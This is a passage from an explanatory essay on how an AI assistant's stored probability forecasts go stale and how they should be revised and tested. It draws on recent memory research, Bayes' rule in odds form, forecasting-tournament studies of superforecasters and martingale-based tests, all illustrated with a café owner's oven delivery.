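No survival study covers the price of one dealer's backup ovens, but the assistant could estimate a rate from the dealer's past price lists or from general knowledge. In *Caching for the Future*, Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues (2026) had a language model score how perishable each stored memory is and estimate how long it will be useful. If the model fails to answer, the system uses a list of keywords instead, and a word such as "today" marks the memory as highly perishable. On the team's own test, with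 time gaps the system had not seen before, it was the only retrieval-based system that clearly did well. Its advantage shrank with stronger language models, and it did worse than its rivals on tasks that required merging old and new facts. Rates estimated this way can distinguish a short-lived fact, such as a lunch order, from a lasting one, such as a home address, but the test does not show that they are accurate enough to justify lowering confidence from 95% to 76%.

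### Old facts in an assistant's memory

*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) found that models do not become less sure of a fact on their own as it ages. The paper tested six open models on facts such as who coaches a football club, some of which had changed since the models' training. Asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel, who had left years before. Methods that rely on a model's uncertainty scored between 0.49 and 0.57 at picking out the changed facts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector trained on the models' internal activity scored between 0.83 and 0.95, so that activity contains some trace of the change, but the confidence users see does not reflect it. The models are small and their training ended between 2022 and 2024. Still, an assistant should work out the age of a fact from dates and not from how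 sure it seems.

Those dates can be wrong when the assistant answers from training instead of a search. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compared when models stop being right with when they stop claiming to know. For GPT-5, both fell in the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's stated cutoff. Llama 3.3 did no better than chance after the second quarter of 2021 but kept claiming knowledge for seven more quarters, and its official cutoff was later still. Using that official cutoff to date the assistant's newest evidence would make old facts look more than two years newer than they are.

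Assistants often keep using old information even when the conversation contains newer information. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 cases in which a later remark makes an earlier one untrue without saying so. For example, a user who cycles to work every day mentions months later that they have broken a leg, and then asks for a commuting plan. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 55.2% of the checks. In the easier half of the cases, it recognised that the old fact no longer held 92% of the time when asked directly, but objected only 30% of the time when the question assumed the old fact, as in a request for a bike maintenance plan.

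People who come back to old advice are likely to ask the second type of question. The café owner will ask what to do with the €2,000 she saved by not reserving a backup, and the assistant may help her spend it without either of them checking whether the 85% still holds.

Adding a new fact next to the old one does not reliably stop a model from repeating the old one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models four numbered statements and told them that a higher number replaces a lower one on the same subject. With the newest fact and three unrelated statements, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers swapped one unrelated statement for the outdated version of the fact, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell to 44.6% and the larger Qwen3's to 87.8%. Every new error repeated the outdated fact. The test somewhat exaggerates the problem,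 because the outdated facts were often true in the real world and the replacements were invented.

Chao and colleagues built a prototype that labels old facts as new information comes in. It marks each entry as active or stale, and marks a subject as unknown if the old value no longer holds and no new one is certain. This raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, although the model still failed most requests that required it to apply the change without being prompted. For the café owner's grinder, the "unknown" label lets the assistant stop treating an old figure as current without making up a new one. Stale entries are also worth keeping because, as *PACMI* (2026) points out, they can remain valid as a record of the past, and they show which other entries depended on them.

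### A falling figure, an expiry date or a fresh check

Several memory systems automatically lower their confidence figures over time. *Springdrift* (2026) halves the confidence of a stored fact every 30 days by default. After 31 days, the oven's 85% chance of arriving in time would fall to 42%, and its 15% chance of *not* arriving in time would fall to 7%. The two must add up to 100% but would total only 49%, so neither could still be a probability. The developers verified only the formula's mathematical properties, such as that confidence falls smoothly and halves on time.

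Most such figures are meant for ranking which memories the assistant should look at first. *Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) sets half-lives by hand for eleven types of personal facts, from 4 days for facts such as travel plans to 19 days for facts about identity, such as where somebody works. The 19 days can't be an estimate of how long a job lasts, since far fewer than half of people change jobs in that time. For ten of the eleven types, making the rate four times faster or slower hardly affected which memories the system retrieved. This is convenient for a search tool, but it means that good search results can't show whether the rates are right.

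Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood (2026), in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, measure age in messages instead of days. If the owner wrote nothing in March, her facts would not age that month. They also found that using the decayed weights to rank memories made the right answer harder to find, by 5.3 percentage points, so they use decay only to move old facts into an archive. In *Zengram-Lite* (2026), time lowers a fact's importance, but only a confirmation or a contradiction changes its confidence. That is right for the oven forecast but wrong for the price of the backup, where confidence would still be 95% after two years.

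An expiry date is easier to understand and harder to misread as a measurement. It works best when something will happen on that date. An owner who reads "This holds until 20 March, when the shipping notice is due" knows when to look and why. Without such an event, the date is arbitrary. *NeuSymMS* (2026) deactivates short-term facts after 24 hours if nobody has used them, which keeps the memory tidy but has nothing to do with whether the facts are true. Expiry dates that come too early are also a problem. When Zhang and Choi tested GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to answer 79% of the questions whose answers had not changed.

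Of the three designs, only a fresh check when the user returns can show what happened. NICE worked this way during the pandemic. Its staff searched for new evidence every week and looked at ongoing trials every month, but an update still took 29 days on average to appear after the decision to make it. An assistant can search in seconds, but it may find nothing about one dealer's stock, and the owner may not return before 1 April. Even after checking, an assistant needs to set its confidence carefully. When Zhang and Choi gave DPR an up-to-date Wikipedia, its accuracy rose from 17.1% to 19.6%, but its confidence was still off by 37 points on average. When they kept the old Wikipedia and aged DPR's confidence, it was off by 23.5 points.

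The strongest objection to automatic ageing is false precision. The 78% for the grinder depends on a rate that the assistant mostly guessed, yet it looks measured. If the true rate is half as fast, the figure after six weeks should be 86%, and if it is twice as fast, 66%. Suppose the wholesaler is two hours away and the owner would make the trip only for a 75% chance or better. Whether she should go then depends on how fast the true rate is, and she can't tell that from a bare "78%".

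A rough rate is still good enough to decide when to check. The grinder's figure would fall below 75% after about seven weeks at the assumed rate and after less than four weeks at the faster one. The assistant can keep the original 95%, with its date, and plan to check again within three weeks. *Chronofy* (2026) uses decay this way, requesting new data instead of giving a low-confidence answer once the most outdated fact in a chain of reasoning falls below a threshold. Zhang and Choi similarly looked up an answer only if it had at least a 50% chance of having changed. They searched for fewer than half of the questions and got 20.5% right, slightly more than the 19.6% they got by searching every time.

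Sometimes nobody can check, for instance because the wholesaler is closed and the owner has to leave now. The assistant should then give her the aged figure as a range, such as "roughly 65% to 85%, not checked for six weeks". Giving this range is more honest than repeating the old 95%, and Zhang and Choi's results suggest that, for facts that lapse, even a crude adjustment for age is better than none. For the oven, the assistant should repeat the 85% and add that nobody has looked for the shipping notice, which she can do from her phone before the reservation closes.

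## How far to move when news arrives, and what the best human forecasters do

Suppose the owner does look, and on 12 March she finds a new message from the oven's supplier. It asks customers for patience because demand is high, but doesn't mention a delay. Some customers who get this message still receive their ovens on time, so it doesn't prove that hers will be late, but customers whose ovens arrive late get it more often. The chance of a late oven was 15%, and the assistant now has to work out how far to raise it.

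### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A 15% chance of a late oven means odds of 15 to 85, or 3 to 17. The assistant multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the news is if the oven will be late than if it will be on time:

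new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If the message is three times as common for late orders as for on-time ones, the odds become 9 to 17. The chance of a late oven is then 9 out of 26, or about 35%. A weaker hint, such as another customer's complaint about slow replies, might be only 1.3 times as common for late orders, which would raise the chance to about 19%.

| News | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a late oven | Chance of a late oven | Better choice |
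|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 to 17 | 15% | Wait |
| Complaint about slow replies | 1.3 | 3.9 to 17 | 19% | Wait |
| Message about high demand | 3 | 9 to 17 | 35% | Reserve |

The owner should reserve the backup once the chance of a late oven passes 25%, which is odds of 1 to 3. Those odds are about 1.9 times the odds at the current 15%, so any single piece of news with a ratio above 1.9 should change her decision. Several weaker hints can also change it. Two independent hints with a ratio of 1.3 each raise the chance to 23%, and a third raises it to 28%. An assistant that dismissed each hint as too small to matter would still be telling her 15%.

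The assistant can estimate the ratio from past orders. Of the supplier's last 40 ovens, 8 were late. Suppose the message went to 3 of those 8 customers and to 4 of the 32 whose ovens came on time. That is 37.5% against 12.5%, a ratio of 3. The message is informative even though most customers with late ovens never got it, because it was much rarer among the others. Such small counts give only a rough ratio. If 2 of the customers with late ovens had received the message instead of 3, the ratio would be 2 and the chance of a late oven 26%, barely enough to justify the backup. Often the assistant will have no counts and will have to guess the ratio. It should then try a lower and a higher guess to see whether the owner's decision changes.

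### Counting one fact twice

Multiplying ratios works only if each piece of news adds new information. Suppose the assistant reads the message in the owner's mail and then finds the same text on the supplier's website. If it counts both, it multiplies the odds by 3 twice, and the chance of a late oven rises to 61%. But the supplier would post the text on its website whether or not this oven was late, so the second copy has a ratio of 1 and the chance should stay at 35%.

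An assistant that checks every day can make this mistake with a single message. If it rereads the message each morning and revises its latest figure, it will report 35% on the first day, 61% on the second and 83% on the third. It can avoid this by keeping a list of the evidence it has already counted and calculating each new figure from the original 15%.

Partial overlap is harder to handle. In the earlier example, a missing shipping notice lowered the chance of arrival from 85% to 67%, a ratio of about 2.8. If the notice is still missing on 21 March, the assistant might multiply 3 by 2.8 and get a 60% chance of a late oven. But high demand can cause both the message and the missing notice, so the assistant has already counted part of the bad news. It needs the ratio for the missing notice among customers who got the message. If that is 1.5, the chance is 44%. The assistant will usually have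 to estimate this ratio by judgment.

Two estimates of the same event need to be combined differently from two separate pieces of news. If the dealer puts the chance of a late oven at 30% and the courier puts it at 40%, they have probably relied on much the same facts. Averaging the estimates to 35% is a reasonable start, because treating each as a separate piece of bad news would count the shared facts twice.

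With real news, forecasters have to estimate the likelihood ratio themselves. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, note that people have reacted both too little and too much to news in experiments, surveys and field data. The habits of accurate forecasters might show how to avoid both errors.

### How a forecasting tournament scored revisions

Much of the evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited volunteers to forecast world events. It won a tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. A typical question was whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria on a given date. Forecasters gave a probability and could change it at any time until the question closed.

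*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) used these data to study how accurate forecasters revise. The main sample was 515 people who worked alone, could not see anyone else's forecasts and had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. Half of the 481 questions stayed open for 81 days or longer.

The tournament scored every forecaster every day, using the Brier score on the scale from 0 to 2. A forecast stayed in force until the forecaster replaced it, much as the 85% stays in the café owner's chat. Suppose the oven's arrival had been a tournament question, open from 1 March to 14 April, and the oven came late. A forecaster who raised the chance of a late oven from 15% to 35% on 12 March, the day of the message, would average about 1.0. Making the same change on 28 March would give an average of 1.2, and never making it would give 1.4.

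For days before a person's first forecast on a question, the researchers filled in the average score of the other forecasters. They also compared each person's scores with everyone else's on the same question, so nobody could look skilled by choosing easy questions.

A bad first forecast worsens a person's accuracy score and also requires a large correction later, so comparing revisions with accuracy on the same questions risked circular reasoning. Atanasov and colleagues therefore split each person's questions at random into two halves. They measured how the person revised in one half and how accurate the person was in the other, and repeated this with 50 different splits.

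### Frequency, size and restating

The average forecaster made 2.0 forecasts per question, including the first, and changed their forecast by 20 percentage points at a time. About 19% of entries repeated the forecaster's previous number.

All of these habits predicted accuracy on the other half of the questions. The table gives the Brier scores that the researchers' model predicts for an untrained forecaster who is one standard deviation below or above average on one habit and average on the others. A forecaster who is average on every habit would score 0.36.

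| Habit | Low value | Score | High value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Average size of a change | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
| Share of entries that restate the last forecast | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

Forecasters who changed their forecasts often tended to score better, as did those who made small changes. Those who more often restated a forecast without changing it tended to score slightly worse, though this link could be due to chance once the researchers accounted for intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness.

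The combination of size and frequency mattered most. Forecasters who made small, frequent changes scored 0.292 on average, compared with 0.432 for those who made large, infrequent ones. They were also much better calibrated. The other two groups fell in between, at 0.374 for large, frequent changes and 0.394 for small, infrequent ones.

Each season, the project named the top 2% of forecasters superforecasters and put them in teams together. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions for two years in a row, whereas a group that had only been lucky would have fallen back towards the average. The 175 superforecasters whom Atanasov and colleagues examined separately made 5.1 forecasts per question and changed their forecasts by 11 points at a time.

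Superforecasters also had training and worked in teams, so the habits measured by those two numbers can't account for the whole gap between them and the main sample. Among superforecasters, small changes predicted accuracy as strongly as they did among ordinary forecasters. The link between frequent updating and accuracy was about a third weaker and could have been due to chance in a sample of that size.

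### Why small steps don't fix a poor first estimate

Atanasov and colleagues scored each person's first and last forecasts separately to see where the advantage came from. People who revised their forecasts in small steps were already ahead on their first forecasts, but their lead was much smaller by the last. People who revised often were no better than others at the start but clearly better at the end.

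The two habits also went with different traits. Frequent updaters logged in more, clicked on more news links, knew more about politics and scored higher on open-mindedness. Small-step updaters did not exceed others on any of these measures, but they did better on reasoning tests. Atanasov's Scientific American article *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes* compares the frequent updaters to Aesop's tortoise and the small-step updaters to the hare.

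So a small step was mostly a sign that the forecaster had little to correct. If the café owner's assistant confuses two ovens and starts with a 40% chance of a late delivery when the evidence supports 15%, it should move the full 25 points as soon as it finds the error. At two points a day, the correction would take almost two weeks, and the forecast would be too high every day until then.

Atanasov and colleagues tested this by recalculating everybody's forecasts with larger or smaller steps. For instance, a person who had gone from 25% to 45% and then to 9% would, with steps 30% larger, have gone from 25% to 51% and then to about 4%. They then scored the last forecast in each series:

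- Making every step 20% to 30% larger improved scores by about 0.3% on average.
- Making every step smaller made scores worse, by up to 4%.
- About 65% of people would have done better with larger steps and 25% with smaller ones.

Shrinking everybody's steps made the forecasts less accurate, which suggests that small steps don't themselves cause accuracy and that forecasters as a group moved slightly too little. (A different test, which compares the total movement in a series of forecasts with the uncertainty at the start, suggests that they moved too much.) Either way, adjusting the steps could help only a little. People who naturally took small steps had an average score of 0.22 on their last forecasts, compared with 0.29 for those who took large ones, a far bigger difference than any adjustment produced.

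The evidence for frequent updating is somewhat stronger, because the benefit appears where fresh information would be expected to help. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), an earlier study of the tournament's first two years, covered 743 forecasters and 199 questions. The number of forecasts per question had the strongest link with accuracy of all the traits and habits measured. Its correlation with the Brier score was −0.49, where −1 would mean that more forecasts always went with a lower, and therefore better, score. The correlation was −0.30 for time spent thinking before a forecast and −0.23 for the most predictive intelligence test.

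The effect of updating frequency on accuracy disappeared when Mellers and colleagues scored only first forecasts, and grew when they scored only last forecasts. Frequent updaters didn't start out more accurate, so their advantage came from returning to the question, although the study can't rule out that they also made better use of what they found. The average forecaster in this sample rarely returned, making only 1.58 forecasts per question.

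### What an hour of training changed

The links so far are correlations, but the project also ran an experiment. It randomly assigned some forecasters to a course on reasoning with probabilities, which took at most an hour, and gave the others no training. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that the course improved Brier scores by 6% to 12% in each of the four years.

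The course taught people to start from base rates, average independent evidence and revise in proportion to how informative each piece of news was. It gave no general advice to make small revisions. Even so, Atanasov and colleagues found that trained forecasters changed their forecasts by 19 points at a time on average, compared with 22 for untrained ones. The trained forecasters also revised about 15% more often, though that difference could be due to chance.

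Atanasov and colleagues estimate that the smaller steps accounted for about 29% of the training's effect on accuracy. That estimate assumes that the smaller steps themselves improved accuracy. The training may instead have improved people's first forecasts, for example by making them look up base rates, which left them less to correct.

One finding from Chang and colleagues supports this second explanation. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box for each course principle they had used. Forecasts were more accurate when people reported using comparison classes, the groups of similar cases from which base rates come. Reporting "adjust and update" made no difference. People chose which boxes to tick, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment, but it suggests that an assistant gains more from a good base rate on 1 March than from any rule about how far to move later.

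### Later challenges

Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) make the most thorough challenge in *Individual foresight*, which reanalysed the same tournament with a much larger sample of 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions. They object that most studies of the tournament scored people only from their first forecast onwards, so anyone could improve their score by waiting until the answer was clearer. Atanasov and colleagues filled in the missing days with other people's average score, but this only partly solves the problem, because that average also improves over time.

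Schuler and colleagues propose a score that treats a day without a forecast as if the person had given every answer the same probability. It also gives later days more weight, on the grounds that errors are less excusable when more information is available. They compared it with several other scores.

Schuler and colleagues also found that people who took larger steps scored worse under every scoring rule. Apart from membership of a superforecaster team, no other variable they tested was linked nearly as strongly to scores. They explain the link with step size much as Atanasov and colleagues do, by saying that people have to make large changes when their first forecasts turn out to be wrong. The link between how often people updated and how well they scored depended on the scoring rule.

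The benefit of training looks less certain, because it appeared under the ordinary Brier score but not under any scoring rule that took timing into account. Schuler and colleagues set a very strict standard of proof because they were testing 29 variables at once, so they could have missed a modest effect. Atanasov and colleagues did find one using daily scores, in their smaller sample of active forecasters. Training probably made forecasts more accurate, but it is less clear that it helped people to be accurate early.

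Both teams used data from one tournament, so neither shows whether the pattern holds elsewhere. Atanasov and colleagues mention a 2009 study of supply-chain planning by Fildes and colleagues that found nearly the opposite. When experts adjusted a statistical model's forecasts, small changes made the forecasts worse and large ones improved them. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that some of the small changes served mainly to show that the experts were paying attention. They also note that the experts were correcting a model's forecast, while tournament forecasters revised their own and knew the reasoning behind it.

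Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, describe the links between habits and skill as correlational. They consider the findings more useful to tournament organisers who want to identify good forecasters than to forecasters who want to improve.

### What carries over to an assistant that checks every day

Checking often is the easiest habit for an assistant to copy. Volunteer forecasters had to spend time and effort to return to a question, which is probably why most of them rarely did. An assistant with a scheduled task can check the owner's mail, the supplier's website and the courier's tracking page every morning with little effort.

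The evidence that extra revisions help does not extend to revising every day. It covers people who made two to five forecasts on questions that typically stayed open for almost three months. An assistant that changed its figure daily would make 30 forecasts in one month, far beyond anything in the tournament data. Atanasov and colleagues warn that extra revisions may help less, or even do harm, as people revise more often, because each one is another chance to react to something irrelevant.

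Small errors of this kind add up quickly if they are all in the same direction. Suppose that every morning the assistant finds another general article about shipping problems. The articles have no bearing on this oven, so each should have a ratio of 1, but the assistant treats each as slightly bad news, with a ratio of 1.1. On the seventh morning, the chance of a late oven passes 25% and the assistant tells the owner to pay €2,000 for the backup. After 30 mornings the chance is about 75%, although nothing has happened to the order.

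The assistant should therefore check every day but revise only when it finds relevant evidence that it hasn't already counted, or when something due by then has failed to happen. On other days it can record that it looked and leave the probability alone. In the tournament, people who often re-entered the same number scored slightly worse (forecasts left untouched didn't count as re-entries). But they may have ignored some news or settled for a rough guess, while an assistant that has searched the likely sources and found nothing has a good reason to keep its figure.

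The typical step of 11 points does not carry over to deliveries, where news comes in a few large pieces. Atanasov and colleagues caution that their results may not apply in such settings, which include clinical trials and professional sport. A shipping notice should raise the chance of arrival by 12 points at once, a missing one should lower it by 18, and a cancelled order should take it to zero. In the tournament itself, about three-quarters of the questions concerned an event that did not happen by its deadline. On the rest, the link between small steps and accuracy was weaker and could have been due to chance, although only 165 forecasters had answered enough of those questions to be included.

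Small steps are also a poor way for the owner to judge her assistant. They were informative about the volunteers because nobody had told the volunteers to take small steps. A developer could program an assistant to change its figure by no more than a few points at a time, and it would look like a superforecaster however poor its first estimate was. Large swings without large news are still a warning sign. Only direct tests can show whether current language models change their estimates by the right amount when they see new evidence.

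The tournament's scoring also doesn't match what the owner needs. It weighted accuracy equally on every day, and the forecasters had no particular decision to make. The owner can reserve the backup for the same price on any day up to 1 April. If the assistant's figure is wrong for most of March but right on the 31st, its average score will be poor, but she will still make the right decision.

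## Testing whether a series of revisions is sound

Nobody can score the assistant's oven forecasts until the oven arrives or the café opens without it, and by then the owner has already had to decide. A developer who keeps the assistant's past forecasts can judge its revisions earlier, because sound revisions follow rules that hold whatever the outcome. Testing whether revisions follow these rules requires many forecasts, so the tests are more useful to the developer than to an owner with one oven.

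### Why sound revisions average zero

About 15 of the same 100 café owners will get their ovens late. About 2 of those 15 are among the 60 owners who have a shipping notice by 1 April, and about 13 are among the 40 who don't. The notices don't delay or speed up any oven, so the total is still 15. The revised chances of a late oven, 3% with a notice and 33% without, must therefore average 15% when weighted by group size.

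The same counting works for any news and any number of groups, which is why the martingale property holds:

E[later probability | what the assistant knows today] = today's probability

E stands for the average over everything that might happen. If an assistant expects the supplier's next email to raise its confidence on average, it should raise its confidence now.

The rule also holds within any group of orders that somebody could pick out today, such as those whose chance of being late rose last week. The assistant could take those rises into account when it set its current figures, so the next changes in this group should average zero too. If they don't, the assistant has failed to use information it had.

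### Whether one revision predicts the next

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, built a test on this that requires only the forecasts themselves. He took successive forecasts of the same quantity and checked whether earlier revisions predicted later ones. Suppose the supplier's message of 12 March justifies raising the chance of a late oven from 15% to 35%, and no other news comes that week. Three assistants might respond like this:

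| Assistant | 11 March | 12 March | 13 March | 14 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Too slow | 15% | 25% | 30% | 32.5% |
| Too jumpy | 15% | 55% | 35% | 35% |

The slow assistant moves only halfway to the right figure each day, so a rise predicts another rise, while a rise from the jumpy assistant predicts a fall. Over many orders, the first fault produces a positive correlation between successive revisions and the second produces a negative one.

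Nordhaus ran 51 such tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. If the forecasters had used all the information in their own past forecasts, about half of the correlations would have been positive. But 50 of the 51 were positive, so these forecasters generally revised their forecasts too slowly.

The slow assistant's halfway rule comes from Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*. They imagine a forecaster who knows the best forecast but doesn't want to move too far from the previous one, so compromises between the two. People who publish forecasts under their own name have an obvious reason to do this. An assistant might do it because its old answer is still in the chat.

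Averaging can cause the same pattern. Suppose the dealer and the courier both put the chance of a late oven at 15%, and both should raise it to 35% after the same news. If the dealer does so on Monday and the courier on Thursday, their average rises to 25% on Monday and 35% on Thursday. Each of them made a single sound revision, but an assistant that reports the average is revising too slowly. On Monday it should have asked whether the courier had heard the news.

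A developer can use the result to correct the assistant. If each rise in confidence tends to be followed by another half as large, the rises add up to twice the first one, so the assistant should make its first rise twice as large.

### When a steady drift is sound

A figure that creeps in one direction for weeks can be sound, even though it looks like the slow assistant's. The martingale property requires the average expected change to be zero, but it doesn't require the figure to rise as often as it falls. If a small move one way is likely and a large move the other way is unlikely, most series will drift.

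The forecast starts at a 60% chance that a safety inspector will visit the café within 60 days. After 30 days, there is a 37% chance that the inspector has visited and the forecast is 100%, and a 63% chance that the inspector hasn't and the forecast is 37%. The average is 0.37 × 100% + 0.63 × 37%, which is 60% after rounding.

The imbalance is even greater from one day to the next. On the first day the figure has a 98.5% chance of falling by about 0.6 points and a 1.5% chance of rising by 40. It will almost certainly be lower tomorrow, but the owner can't use this to improve today's figure. If she cut it in advance, it would be too low in the cases where the inspector comes.

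Drift of this kind is common, even without a deadline. When a figure is well above 50%, the next piece of news will often favour the likelier outcome and push the figure up. The inspector's visit is an exception, because on most days nothing happens even if the visit is coming. The oven has an 85% chance of arriving on time, and that figure has a 60% chance of rising by 12 points and a 40% chance of falling by 18. If it rises in three cafés out of five, the larger falls in the other two offset the rises, so the rises don't show that the assistant should have started higher.

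A tester therefore has to include the cases that ended early. If 100 cafés were waiting for an inspector, about 63 would still be waiting after 30 days, and the assistant's figure for each would have fallen every day. For the other 37, the figure would have jumped to 100%. A tester who left those 37 out would wrongly conclude that the assistant was too slow to give up on the visit.

### Comparing movement with uncertainty

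Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, test a different consequence of the martingale property. A forecaster who changes their mind a lot should, on average, end up knowing more. They measure the two sides of this as follows:

- **Movement** is the sum of the squared changes in the probability.
- **Uncertainty** is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. It is also the Brier score that a calibrated forecaster should expect.

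On average, movement should equal the fall in uncertainty. To see why, take a single revision from p to q. The difference between the two quantities simplifies to one product:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

A sound forecaster's q averages p, so the right-hand side averages zero, and the same holds for a whole series of revisions. The right-hand side is positive when the figure moves back towards 50%, so too much movement means the forecaster keeps becoming confident and then losing that confidence.

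The shipping notice passes this test. It moves the 85% to 97% or 67%, which gives an average squared change of 0.6 × 0.12² + 0.4 × 0.18² = 0.0216. Uncertainty falls from 0.1275 to an average of 0.1059, which is also a drop of 0.0216.

Now suppose that the assistant's chance of a late oven goes through these changes:

| What happens | Chance of a late oven | Squared change | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
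| First estimate | 15% | | 0.1275 |
| Message about high demand | 35% | 0.0400 | 0.2275 |
| Supplier says the parts are in stock | 20% | 0.0225 | 0.1600 |
| Shipping notice doesn't come | 35% | 0.0225 | 0.2275 |
| Oven arrives on time | 0% | 0.1225 | 0 |

Movement is 0.2075 and the fall in uncertainty is 0.1275, so the figure moved 63% more than a sound forecast starting at 15% does on average.

### Why it takes many series

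That 63% excess is no evidence against the assistant, because even the simplest sound forecast misses the average by more. If the forecast stays at 15% until the outcome is known, its movement is 0.0225 when the oven is on time and 0.7225 when it is late. Weighted by their probabilities of 85% and 15%, these average exactly 0.1275.

A single series can fail the test only if it is extremely jumpy. By one of Augenblick and Rabin's formulas, a sound forecast that starts at 15% has at most a 5% chance of a movement above about 1.95. The assistant would reach that by swinging from 15% to 85% and back twice. The formula allows for the worst case, so the true limit is probably lower.

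A single calm series can never fail the test. If the inspector doesn't come within the 60 days, that forecast falls from 60% to 0% in tiny steps, with a total movement of about 0.006 against a starting uncertainty of 0.24. Sound forecasts of this kind end that way 40% of the time, even though the revisions look far too slow.

Across many series, good and bad luck balance out, so a tester can check whether the average difference between movement and the fall in uncertainty is zero. The series can start at different probabilities and concern different kinds of events. Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total movement of at least 3 as a rule of thumb. For forecasts that start at 15%, that takes about 24 finished forecasts, which need to be fairly independent. If the same strike delayed 24 ovens, the forecasts for them would provide little more evidence than one forecast.

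Even then, the test detects only large faults. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who started at 50% and received a long run of clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. One forecaster overreacted, treating each ratio as about 3.7. The test detected this overreaction in 23% of simulations with 30 series and in 62% with 100 series. Tests based on correlations between successive revisions did worse, detecting it at most 14% of the time with 100 series.

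### What the test found in real forecasts

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three large sets of forecasts. The last column shows movement divided by the fall in uncertainty, which should be close to 1 for a sound forecaster.

| Forecasts | Size | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers forecasting world events, 2011–2014 | 3,408 people, 291 events | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs, a baseball website that estimates each team's chance during a game | 11,753 games | 0.93 |
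| Betfair, a betting exchange, during sports matches | 286,257 events | 1.05 |

The volunteers in the IARPA tournament moved their forecasts 20% too much. This seems to be a lasting habit, because among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in one half of the year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the other half. Careless typing can't easily explain the excess, since entries near 50% would typically have to be off by about 13 points to produce a ratio of 1.20.

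This appears to contradict Atanasov and colleagues, who found that slightly larger steps would have improved most people's last forecasts. Both findings can be true if people react too much to minor news and too little to major news. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found this pattern in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. A forecaster with both faults would revise back and forth in response to minor stories but revise too little after the decisive one. In the oven example, the remedy would be to ignore most general articles about shipping and to trust a shipping notice fully.

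FanGraphs' win probabilities moved slightly too little, possibly because the game has changed. Its algorithm looks up how often teams won from similar positions over about the past ten years. If teams with a certain late lead used to win 90% of the time and now always win, the site's figure stays too low until the game ends. An assistant that relies on a supplier's old delivery record could make the same mistake after the supplier has improved.

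The ratio for Betfair's prices was closest to 1, and it fell to 1.01 when Augenblick and Rabin left out very small trades. But prices overreacted early in the matches and underreacted later, and these errors nearly cancelled out in the average. A developer should therefore test the assistant's early and late revisions separately.

The ratio doesn't show what caused the fault. Overreacting to news and forgetting old evidence both push it above 1, but forgetting can push it much higher. In another simulation with clues of the same strength, a forecaster who treated each likelihood ratio of 3 as about 3.9 scored 1.27. One who forgot part of the earlier evidence at every step, so that odds of 9 to 1 counted as only about 5 to 1, scored 2.44. If an assistant scores well above 1, the developer should first check whether the base rate has dropped out of its memory.

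Random noise raises the ratio too. Suppose an assistant's answers to the same question typically vary by 5 points from day to day for no reason. By Augenblick and Rabin's formula, that adds about 0.005 to movement each day, or 0.15 over 30 days, which is more than the oven's entire expected movement of 0.1275. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that if a person's beliefs really do change at random, these fluctuations may be a fault that the test should detect. They are a fault for the owner, because she acts on the figure she reads on 1 April.

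Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, used one language model to estimate the beliefs of five others from their written reasoning as they chose laboratory experiments. The noise in those estimates would have made even a perfect forecaster seem to change its beliefs too much. Akke and colleagues corrected for this in Augenblick and Rabin's test and in a related one, the Martingale Score, which He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) had developed for language models, and found that the five models' beliefs still moved too much.

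### Forecasts of a date instead of a yes or no

The owner may prefer to know when the oven will come. Suppose the assistant's best guess moves from 8 April to 12 April, back to 8 April and then to 12 April again. Augenblick and Rabin prove that the best guesses alone can't show that such a series is unsound. The tester also has to know how uncertain the assistant was, because a four-day change is trivial if there is a small chance that the oven won't come for a year.

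With that information, the rule for probabilities also applies here. Movement in the best guess, measured as the sum of its squared changes, should on average equal the fall in variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. If the assistant started with a standard deviation of five days, the squared changes should add up to 25 on average by the time the oven arrives. Three moves of four days each already total 48.

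Wilkinson and Ferro go further and test the whole forecast, including the chance that it gives to every possible date. Their method has four steps:

1. Take two successive forecasts, such as Monday's and Tuesday's.
2. Draw a date at random from Tuesday's forecast, with likelier dates coming up more often.
3. Find where that date falls in Monday's forecast, for example later than 70% of its probability.
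4. Repeat this for each pair of successive forecasts, and use the actual arrival date for the last forecast.

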